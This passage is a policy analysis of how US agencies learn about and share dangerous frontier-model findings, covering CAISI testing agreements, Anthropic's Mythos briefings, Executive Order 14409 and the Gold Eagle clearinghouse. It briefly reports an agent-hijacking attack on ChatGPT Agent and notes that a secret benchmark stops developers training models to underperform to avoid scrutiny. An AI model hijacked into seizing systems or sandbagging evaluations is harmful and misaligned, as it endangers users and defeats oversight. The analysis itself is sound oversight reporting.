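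### The route from a developer to the agencies

If the developer in the power grid case had given its model to the institute in early 2025, the institute's staff could have found the danger without using any secrets. They would have told the developer and the national security adviser, then decided which other agencies needed to know.

The NSA could have repeated the test using classified information about the grid. It would have needed access to the model, through a copy or otherwise, but the memorandum provided for moving companies' models only into Energy's facilities. So the NSA would have had to make its own arrangement with the company or work through the institute, perhaps as part of TRAINS. It would then have had 30 days to send the institute whatever secrecy rules allowed it to share. If either agency judged the danger to the public significant, the institute would have told the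 developer and recommended ways to reduce it.

The arrangement was weakest at CISA, the agency that would have had to warn the power companies. The institute could treat CISA as an appropriate recipient, and colleagues on the task force could alert it, but the public text required neither. The text also did not direct any agency to warn grid operators.

While Executive Order 14110 was in force, results from a large developer's own tests would have gone to Commerce's export control bureau instead. NSM-25 did not order the bureau to pass them to the institute.

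### What agencies are known to have done

The timetable left most of the work to the next administration. The coordination group had to form by December 8, 2024, but the NSA and the Department of Energy had until February 21, 2025, a month after Trump took office, to develop their tests. The institute's deadline for testing two models was April 22, and the first reports to the president were due on July 21. All of these deadlines passed well before the White House rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in June 2026.

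The framework appeared on time, and the TRAINS Taskforce was at work within weeks. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart also published results from pre-release tests of two models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Anthropic had released its model two days before Biden signed the memorandum, so only the o1 tests could have been a response to it. CAISI later completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, so the institute very probably met the target of two, though perhaps not by the deadline.

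The Department of Energy began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks before the memorandum ordered it to run such tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the pilot program had moved on to a newer model and would last until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings. The pilot shows that the department could examine a frontier model in a top secret setting, but not whether it could finish within 30 days of receiving a model or whether the president ever received an annual assessment.

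There is less evidence about the NSA's cyber tests. *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 overview from Horizon, an organization that places technical experts in government, cites reporting that the AI Security Center was working with CAISI on evaluations. That is evidence of cooperation by 2026, but it does not show when the NSA first became able to run the tests or what the results were. The task force's remit includes chemical and biological risks, but that does not establish that anyone finished the roadmap or opened the pilot facilities.

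There is no public sign that the AI National Security Coordination Group ever formed, at least under that name. Its members could have met without announcing it or continued the work in another committee. The annual reports are even harder to judge, because agencies wrote them for the president and would have had no reason to publish them. Parts of them would almost certainly have been secret, since agencies also had to report on the classified annex.

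### Objections to the design

The most serious worry was that a civilian institute could not hold or pass on classified findings. NIST normally publishes its work, and its staff could read an NSA result only with the right clearances, rooms and networks. The 30-day rule's exception for classified information was broad enough that the NSA might comply by sending a short summary, or perhaps nothing. The institute could then end up telling a developer that its model was dangerous without being able to explain why.

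The memorandum partly addressed this worry by leaving classified testing to agencies that already held the secrets. The Energy Department's work with Anthropic also suggests that useful findings can reach companies. According to Anthropic, the department's staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. They then listed signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons development rather than, for example, medicine or power generation, and wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with the company.

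Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. Anthropic could not show the Department of Energy its users' private conversations, and the department could not reveal all it knew, so the company generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples the department supplied. The department then checked the classifier's results on these prompts against the correct answers. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

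In real conversations, the classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East, which Anthropic recognized as harmless after reviewing related conversations together. But it also caught test queries from employees who did not know it was running. The company did not need the underlying secrets to build a working defense.

This is good evidence that a secure laboratory can turn a classified finding into something a developer can use. It is weaker evidence that the institute works as a hub, because the Department of Energy dealt with the company directly. The process was also slow. A year may be tolerable for bomb design, where the basic secrets are decades old, but a newly found flaw in grid software could cause damage within days.

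Testing could also move to agencies that already handle secrets. According to Horizon, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, suggested in mid-2025 that the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies could take over evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI and others in the industry have argued for keeping evaluations in a civilian agency. A company may well hesitate to give an unreleased model to an agency that also breaks into computers, and as long as testing is voluntary, it can refuse.

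Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued in a speech on the day of the signing that the safeguards would speed up the government's adoption of AI, because "uncertainty breeds caution" and officials put off using tools they do not trust. In NSPM-11, the Trump White House instead blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that had held back adoption. Sullivan's argument is plausible when officials hesitate because the rules are unclear, but less so when they must complete many procedures before they can use a system.

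CSIS credited the White House with identifying the right obstacles to adoption, such as hiring and purchasing, but noted that agencies had long struggled to reform those areas. Trump won the presidential election twelve days after the signing, and Axios reported that month that it was unclear whether the testing partnerships would survive the transition.

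## New priorities and voluntary testing agreements, January 2025 to May 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation ended developers' duty to report to the Commerce Department on their largest models and computing clusters.

NSM-25 survived the revocation of Biden's order because it was a separate directive. Three days after the revocation, Trump ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy. The memorandum arguably fell within that review, since section 4.8 of Biden's order had called for it, but there is no public sign that officials suspended any part of it. Formally, agencies still had to send their test results to the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, and the institute still had to report to the president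 every year. They may not have done so, since a new administration has little reason to enforce its predecessor's deadlines.

With the reporting duty gone, federal officials would usually learn what an unreleased model could do only if its developer told them or let them test it. A California law partly filled the gap. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office.

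### From safety institute to CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI. He said in the announcement that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center would concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also study foreign AI systems, including any back doors in them, and compare American AI with its competitors. NSM-25 had also told the institute to test for models that act on their own, which Lutnick did not include among his examples.

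Despite the new name, the center's daily work seems to have changed little. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two people familiar with the center who said it had kept testing frontier models much as it did under Biden.

### The AI Action Plan and its sharing center

On July 23, 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of recommended policies that had no legal force until an agency or the president acted on them. Under the plan, CAISI would work with AI developers and with agencies that had expertise in weapons and hacking to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Agencies would also tell companies, where appropriate, about weaknesses they knew of in AI systems.

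The plan's main new proposal for sharing was an AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC. Banks, power companies and other industries have had such centers for years. Members report signs of an attack, and the center's staff warn the others, usually without naming the victim. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House cyber office would set up the center to circulate intelligence on threats to AI security. In the power grid case, it could have provided a regular way to warn the companies that run the grid, which NSM-25 did not include.

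IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own center, took the proposal for a new body as a sign that the administration valued threat intelligence, but its response, *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, favored using existing centers. There is a good case for this. A utility mostly needs to know which of its systems is vulnerable and how to fix it, whether a person or a model found the flaw, and it already has a center that can tell it. But a model's developer might not belong to any center that utilities listen to.

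More than six months later, on February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters that talks about the AI-ISAC were continuing across government and industry and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). There has been no public sign since then that the federal center has opened. A private group with the same name, separate from the center the White House proposed, has also started. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) advertised an October 2025 launch webinar with two former Homeland Security officials as speakers.

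Companies could still report AI problems to CISA. Six days before Biden left office, CISA (2025) issued a playbook explaining how companies could voluntarily share information about AI incidents and software flaws, what legal protections applied and what the agency would do with the reports. But CISA then lost much of its capacity to act on them. Axios reported that by April 2026 more than a third of the agency's workforce had gone and Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million.

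### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI inherited agreements signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers with agreements to five.

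Under these agreements, CAISI can test a model before its release, often without the model's usual safeguards and, if necessary, in a classified setting. Specialists from other agencies may take part. CAISI can also test a model after its release, when new ways of using it may have made it more capable. NIST describes any resulting changes to the product as voluntary.

OpenAI reported in September 2025 that, through this process, CAISI's staff had found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent could take control of the computer systems it was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. This is good evidence that CAISI can get findings to a developer quickly. But the flaws were in OpenAI's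 own product, so OpenAI could fix them without involving anyone else. If a test shows that a model can break into other organizations' software, CAISI has to reach many more people.

NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations as of May 2026, but did not say how many models these covered, how many took place before release or how often CAISI found something serious. The announcement also says that the agreements "support information-sharing", but does not explain what CAISI may pass to the NSA or CISA, or how soon. Transformer reported that in the same month the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements and gave no explanation.

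CAISI had about $15 million for the year, according to Transformer, while its British counterpart had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as CAISI's head. Around the same time, Lutnick invited the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center, according to a report in The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). This may have made CAISI's findings more likely to reach the president, but it also gave political appointees more control over a center whose value to companies depends partly on its technical independence.

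### What CAISI published

Almost everything the public knows about CAISI's measurements comes from its reports on Chinese models. It published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models in 2025, and another of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* found that the model performed roughly as well as the best models had about eight months earlier. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reported that CAISI used nine public benchmarks for that evaluation, in subjects from cybersecurity to mathematics, and that TRAINS had not disclosed which benchmarks it would use for the new pre-release tests.

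CAISI also published methods, including papers on the statistics of model evaluation and on monitoring models after release. It agreed with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI. Civilian agencies could therefore benefit from CAISI's expertise even if they did not belong to TRAINS.

CAISI mostly withheld information about American companies. The model reports that NIST lists from after CAISI was renamed in June 2025 concern Chinese models, and the list does not include results from CAISI's tests of unreleased American models. Commercial confidentiality probably explains much of this, and it does not apply to Chinese models with public weights, which CAISI can test without anyone's permission. Security is another reason, since a detailed account of what a model can attack could help an attacker. As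 a result, outsiders could learn more from CAISI about the models it considered less capable. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

Developers can disclose some of the results themselves. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on new models in mid-2026 listed several weaknesses that the British institute had discovered and none from CAISI. CAISI may have been finding less, or it may have given the companies its findings in confidence.

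### Who learned about Mythos Preview, and when

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, closely resembled the power grid case. The model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). One of them, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In tests, Mythos reproduced a flaw and wrote a working exploit for it on the first attempt 83.1% of the time. Anthropic gave about 40 organizations access so they could search their own software for flaws.

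By March 29, before it announced Mythos, Anthropic was privately warning senior government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks in 2026 much more likely, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which did not name the officials. About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's parent company, and with the heads of two cybersecurity firms. *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026), citing a CNBC report, said they asked about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. It is not clear whether Anthropic's warning prompted the call.

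CISA and CAISI had also received briefings by the time of the announcement. Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026) quotes a company official who said "bringing government into the loop early" had been a priority from the start. But an official would not tell Axios whether Anthropic had briefed the Pentagon. Cyber Daily reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, later confirmed publicly that it had talked to the administration about Mythos and said it would do the same with its next models.

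On April 14 Politico reported that CAISI was running its own tests of Mythos's hacking ability. Staff from at least three congressional committees had received or requested briefings from Anthropic in the previous week, according to Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026). Most of these briefings seem to have come after the announcement, so many in Congress may have learned about Mythos from the news.

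Less is known about how the news reached the NSA. A person familiar with the matter told Defense One that the agency's analysts were "casually chatting" about Mythos just after the announcement, which suggests that at least some of them had received no formal warning. By April 19 the agency had access to the model. One source told Axios that the NSA was among the organizations Anthropic had chosen not to name.

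The most alarming account of what the NSA learned came from Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. He said in June that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". No agency has publicly confirmed this, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* noted. Warner also did not say what the test involved, including the important detail of whether the model started with access to those networks. If his account is roughly right, the government had learned of a serious weakness in its own defenses within about two months, and the public heard of it only because a senator mentioned it.

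Banks received an unusually direct warning. Bessent summoned their chief executives soon after the announcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*. CISA, which would normally help infrastructure companies decide which threats to deal with first, had only a briefing to work from until June.

Anthropic therefore largely decided who heard about the model and when. Its officials are the main source for the early briefings. The company had an interest in appearing responsible, but CAISI's tests and the NSA's use of the model support their account. No public account shows whether CAISI passed its test results to the national security adviser, as NSM-25 still required. Biden's reporting duty would probably have made little difference here, because the company briefed Commerce officials anyway.

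Some officials doubted that Anthropic's warnings were sincere. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), one accused the company of "fear tactics" and of using Mythos to win friends in government. The suspicion was understandable, because calling a product frighteningly powerful also advertises it. But the warning was at least partly right. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, though it was less clear how much better Mythos was at finding them. Officials could not have settled the question from a briefing alone, which is a strong argument for also giving agencies access to the model.

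### Whether the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic cut off information

Anthropic gave these briefings during a legal fight with the Pentagon. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. When it renegotiated terms with Anthropic in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected that those categories were too vague to plan around.

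On February 27, about an hour before a deadline that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given Anthropic, Trump announced that the government would stop using the company's technology. Most agencies had to stop immediately, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, though Trump's post provided for a six-month phase-out. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Federal law defines this as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or spy on a system, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), so critics objected to applying the label to an American company over contract terms.

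The two sides also disagreed about what the designation covered. Hegseth had said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said the formal notice applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their military contracts. Neither interpretation clearly prevented Anthropic from warning officials about a danger. Trump's ban was a bigger problem for testing, because it is hard for an agency to test a model without using it.

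CAISI tested Mythos anyway, which Politico described as quietly sidestepping the ban. Axios reported that by April 17 the ban was on hold during the litigation and Anthropic could work with any part of the government except the Pentagon. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was nonetheless using Mythos.

The Energy Department's work on nuclear risks was more exposed. The department and Anthropic had built their classifier for nuclear conversations together. When Anthropic announced it in August 2025, the company said such risks were hard for a private company to evaluate "acting alone", according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). After Trump's announcement, a spokesperson for the department's nuclear security agency told Salem that the department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic technology. The department has not publicly said how the review ended. If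 it stopped the joint work even briefly, Anthropic would have lost its best source of advice on which conversations about nuclear technology were dangerous, and the department would have lost a way to check that the company's safeguards worked.

The Pentagon's military side may also have lacked some information. Anthropic refused to say whether it had briefed the Pentagon, which could mean that it had not, or only that neither wanted to admit they were talking during a lawsuit. Even if Anthropic gave no briefing, the NSA could have passed on what it knew.

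The dispute made channels for risk information less dependable, though no public evidence shows that it completely cut any of them. Transformer linked Burns's removal from CAISI partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, so the center lost a head who knew one of the leading developers from the inside. Agencies that wanted to use Mythos to defend their networks could not get a clear answer on whether they were allowed to. In April the White House budget office told them by email that it was looking into the matter. Senior technology officials at several agencies were still waiting for guidance in June, according to Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026). The dispute may also explain CISA's late access, but Axios could not establish the reason, and cuts at the agency are another plausible explanation.

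Axios reported that by the end of April the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described one group of officials working to phase out Anthropic's models while another tried to give agencies more access to them. The administration was also rethinking its approach to testing. The day before CAISI announced its three new agreements, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that officials were considering executive action on new models and that many of their ideas had appeared in the Biden order that Trump revoked on his first day.

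## The June 2026 executive order on frontier models

President Trump had planned to sign the executive action that officials were considering in early May on May 21, but he postponed it. Traders Union reported that he objected to parts of the text and did not want to weaken the country's position in AI competition with China. On June 2 he signed a lighter version, Executive Order 14409. It provides for a secret test to identify models with dangerous hacking abilities, a voluntary arrangement for officials to try those models early, and a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds.

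Industry had complained that the May draft would lead to overregulation. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, the draft asked for access to models 90 days before public release, while the signed order asks for access 30 days before. The signed order also states that it does not require licensing. Unlike the draft, it has the commerce secretary act through the director of NIST, the institute that houses CAISI.

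The cut from 90 days to 30 may be smaller than it looks. Section 3(b)(ii) of the White House order provides for officials to get access up to 30 days before a developer releases a model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public release. If the public release came two months after the partners got the model, officials could have had it for about 90 days by then. But the order does not require a gap, and a developer could release a model to its partners and the public in the same week.

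The order divides the work as follows:

| Task | Who is responsible | Whom they must consult | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the classified benchmark and design the access framework | Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) | The national cyber director, the president's science adviser and Commerce (through NIST) | August 1 |
| Determine what counts as a covered frontier model | The NSA's director | The national cyber director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, other Pentagon officials | August 1 for the threshold |
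| Form the clearinghouse | Treasury | The national cyber director, the NSA and CISA | July 2 |

### The classified benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the results. Testers might ask a model to break into a copy of a utility's network and record how far it gets. If the benchmark is secret, its tasks can draw on classified knowledge of real weaknesses, and developers cannot train a model to do well on it, or to do badly to avoid attention. But a developer also cannot work out whether its model is over the threshold, so it has to ask.

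The order does not define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. It leaves the matter to the NSA's director. Section 3(a) is rather loosely worded: it mentions determining "the threshold" and then assigns "such a determination" to the director. On a strict reading, the director sets the threshold but does not necessarily rule on each model. Defense One took this to mean that the NSA formally decides which systems qualify. The process probably has to work that way, since someone with a security clearance must compare the scores with the threshold.

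The director has to consult the head of CISA, which had no guaranteed access to test results under NSM-25. In the power grid case, CISA, which is responsible for warning utilities, would therefore hear about the model around the time the NSA made its decision. Commerce is not on this second list. NIST's director has a say in designing the benchmark, but the NSA can rule on a model without asking CAISI, even though CAISI has experience testing unreleased models.

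The benchmark covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order, and officials would have to learn about the danger through CAISI's testing agreements or from the developer.

### How a model would reach officials

Suppose the developer in the power grid case plans to give its model to a few partners on October 1. In August it asks the government whether the model is covered. The NSA runs the benchmark, and its director consults the other officials and decides that the model is covered. Because officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", the company might receive a detailed explanation or little more than the decision itself.

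Officials could then have the model from September 1, once they and the developer had agreed on terms for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order lists these subjects but leaves the terms to the framework, which the administration has decided not to publish. A developer would care a great deal about insider risk, since one government technician could steal a copy of a model that cost billions of dollars to build. The developer might also want to limit use, for example by barring the NSA from hacking with a model it received for testing.

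In September the NSA could test the model against its classified knowledge of the grid, and CISA could prepare advice for utilities. The company and the government would also choose the trusted partners together, perhaps the firm that makes the grid's control software and several large power companies. This gives the government a role in deciding who gets early access, as noted in a legal analysis on Mondaq. That role could have helped in April, when Anthropic largely chose the first users of Mythos Preview itself and CISA did not get access. It also invites lobbying, because a bank or security firm would gain a lot from having the best available hacking tool before its competitors.

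Smaller organizations are unlikely to be among the first to get access to covered models. Section 2(c) directs CISA to help state and local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

The partners receive the model on October 1. If officials have found something alarming by then, they can ask the company to wait, but the order does not let them require a delay.

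### The argument over a voluntary design

Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also warned that officials might define covered models too narrowly or find that the review period is too short to identify the risks. Developers that join may face more probing questions about how they designed and trained a model and what their own red teams found, which gives companies with embarrassing answers a reason not to join.

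There is still a reasonable case for asking companies to cooperate instead of ordering them to. Biden's reporting duty rested on a disputed use of the Defense Production Act, and the permanent rule was still unfinished when Trump revoked the underlying order, almost 15 months after Biden signed it. The AI Safety Institute reached its first voluntary agreements in only about ten months. Testers also benefit from a developer's help, and a company acting under compulsion might supply only the model, leaving officials to work out how to get the best performance from it.

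Supporters of the lighter order also worry that licensing would cause delays. A six-month approval process would hold back American companies but not their foreign competitors, and defenders would have to wait to use new models to repair their software. The order's opening section makes a similar argument, rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" and promising to work closely with industry. A developer that cooperates gets closer contact with security agencies and might also see classified findings about its own model.

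This case is strongest for companies that already cooperate and weaker for developers that publish their models' weights, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. Nvidia, Meta and the startup Reflection offer such open models in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). None of the three was among the five companies with CAISI testing agreements in May. Officials would gain the most from seeing these models early, but the order gives them no way to require it.

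A mandatory system would need more staff than the government has. The order expands hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the Tech Force, a federal recruiting program that began in December 2025. Defense One reported that the program had brought in only 10 people by late May. Congress could still require tests before release, and the Congressional Research Service lists one bill that would do so for certain models.

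### The demand that Anthropic suspend access

Ten days after signing the order, the administration also used compulsion. On June 12 Anthropic received an export control directive covering two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the demand unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The government cited national security concerns.

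The directive required Anthropic to suspend access for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", and the company said this included its own foreign employees, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains. Export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a kind of export. Although the directive did not order a general shutdown, Anthropic turned both models off for all its customers to make sure that it complied, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

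The administration relaxed the order within weeks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The article says the government forced Anthropic to take the models offline. That was the practical result, although Anthropic decided to cut off American customers as well.

Under section 3(c) of the order, "this section" cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. The clause does not affect agencies' powers under other laws, so Commerce could restrict a model under export control law while the voluntary framework was still being designed elsewhere in the government. Some reports of the signing described the order more broadly, as forbidding agencies to license AI models.

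The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how this approach affects companies' compliance with the broader policy. It could increase or reduce compliance. A developer that has seen Commerce interrupt a competitor's business might bring its next model to the NSA early, hoping to avoid a surprise. Or it might conclude that whatever it tells one agency could be used to support a directive from another. The order's confidentiality terms might reassure the developer, but outsiders have not seen them and cannot check.

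### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse

The administration announced the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on July 14, twelve days after its deadline. Treasury manages it with help from CISA, the rest of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in reports of flaws and rank them. In an August 14 fact sheet, CISA described it as software that receives reports of AI-discovered flaws, checks them and removes duplicates.

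The clearinghouse is operating, according to the government, but how much it has accomplished is harder to establish. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found its value still unclear a month after the launch. There is no public count of the flaws it has received or helped to fix.

The government has not published a list of participants either. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that they included developers of open-source AI models but did not name them, according to Claims Journal. A senior White House official told reporters that Gold Eagle would use closed models too, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. SC Media reported in *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*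 (2026) that Anthropic was expected to take part. This is decent evidence that Anthropic is a participant, though Gold Eagle could use a company's model without the company taking part. The government also has not named the utilities, banks and software makers involved.

Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists other open questions, including how the program chooses software to test, how long participants have findings before everyone else does, and whether a software maker may warn its own customers about a flaw it learns of through the program. The answer to the last question could determine whether a utility outside the program hears about a danger in time.

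### How a software flaw would get fixed

Suppose a trusted partner uses the new model to examine the software that controls circuit breakers in electrical substations and finds a flaw that would let an intruder cut the power. The partner can report it through VINCE, an online system for handling such reports that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs. White House officials presented the platform as new, but GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* describes Gold Eagle as working inside a VINCE platform that CISA already used.

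Automated tools check whether the flaw is real and whether someone has already reported it. The second check is useful because companies running the same model on the same code will tend to find the same flaws. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center can then contact the software's maker. The senior official described a team of government and industry engineers who would decide which flaws were most urgent and fix them while limiting the risk to companies installing the repairs. In July the clearinghouse's administrators were still building a way to share details with those who needed them without leaks, according to The Record.

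The partner might well skip all of this and call the software's maker. Dan Lorenc, the chief executive of the security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that he expected people to see the clearinghouse as a place to go when a flaw needs national coordination, not as the first place to report it. The order also aims to prevent duplicate scans. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, thought that because researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like, a more realistic gain would be to stop federal agencies from duplicating one another's work.

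If the report does go to VINCE, it may have to wait. Moussouris said the CERT Coordination Center could not afford enough analysts, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that submissions could sit for weeks or months. The Congressional Research Service noted that Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027. The White House said the program relied on existing authorities and resources, and the order is subject to whatever money Congress provides. A delay of weeks would defeat the purpose, because attackers can now use AI to write a working exploit within minutes of learning about a flaw. In March the security firm Mandiant found that patches came an average of seven days after attackers had a working exploit.

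A finished patch might not solve the utility's problem. Some industrial systems are custom-built and cannot be patched, so the operator needs another way to block the attack, such as disconnecting the controller from the office network. The utility also may not know that it has the faulty code, since many commercial products contain undocumented open-source components. When hackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, in 2021, CISA and private companies needed months to find and fix the affected software.

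The government could probably help most by telling operators which of a hundred repairs to make first, since it knows which foreign hackers are trying to get into the grid. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, told GovCIO Media & Research that better sharing could be particularly valuable to smaller operators and local governments, which may lack the resources to find flaws themselves.

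Gathering the reports together also creates a danger. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems holding model details and cyber threat data could become a target. Moussouris asked why anyone would hack more than a thousand software projects "if you can hit the bug jackpot all in one place". A thief would get a list of unrepaired flaws, already checked and ranked by importance. CERT centers have held such lists for years, so the danger is not new, but it would grow if the program attracted many more reports. Companies may also worry about the NSA's interest in unrepaired flaws, since the agency advises on the clearinghouse and the order contains no rule on what the agency may do with the reports.

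Several experts objected to Treasury's leading role, though there is some logic to it because Treasury already works with large banks, which were among the first users of Mythos. Moussouris said the department lacked the relationships with researchers and software makers that CISA and the CERT center had built over decades. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the firm Corridor, said the government had no need to step in at all. He also pointed out that Congress had given CISA the job of warning people about flaws, and proposed restoring the agency's staff and partnerships instead of building something new.

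### The law that protects companies when they share

Gold Eagle depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a law with an uncertain future. (The Act is separate from the agency CISA, which has the same initials.) The Act lets companies voluntarily share information about cyber threats with the government and one another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. Companies that follow the Act's rules get broad protection from lawsuits over the sharing itself. The Act also limits what agencies may do with the information and generally bars regulators from using it to punish a company's lawful activities.

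At Gold Eagle's launch, the senior White House official said that without renewal of the Act, "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Without the Act, a bank's lawyers might advise it to say nothing about a flaw it could not yet fix.

Even with the Act in force, some lawyers are cautious. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulatory action or lawsuits. The Act protects the decision to share but does not excuse poor security. If a bank reported a flaw, left it unfixed and later lost customers' money to hackers, the customers could still sue. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, told GovCIO Media & Research that the government had given little detail about how it would protect companies that reported voluntarily, and called for stronger protections.

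The Act applies even less clearly to test results. It was written for information such as a specific flaw in a breaker controller. It may not cover a developer's finding that its model is good at attacking power grids in general, and it clearly doesn't cover a finding about biological weapons.

Congress gave the Act a ten-year term that ended on September 30, 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). The Act lapsed for about six weeks, until Congress revived it on November 12, and again for several days after January 30, 2026. Congress then extended it through September. On September 1, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a short-term spending package would extend it to December 11.

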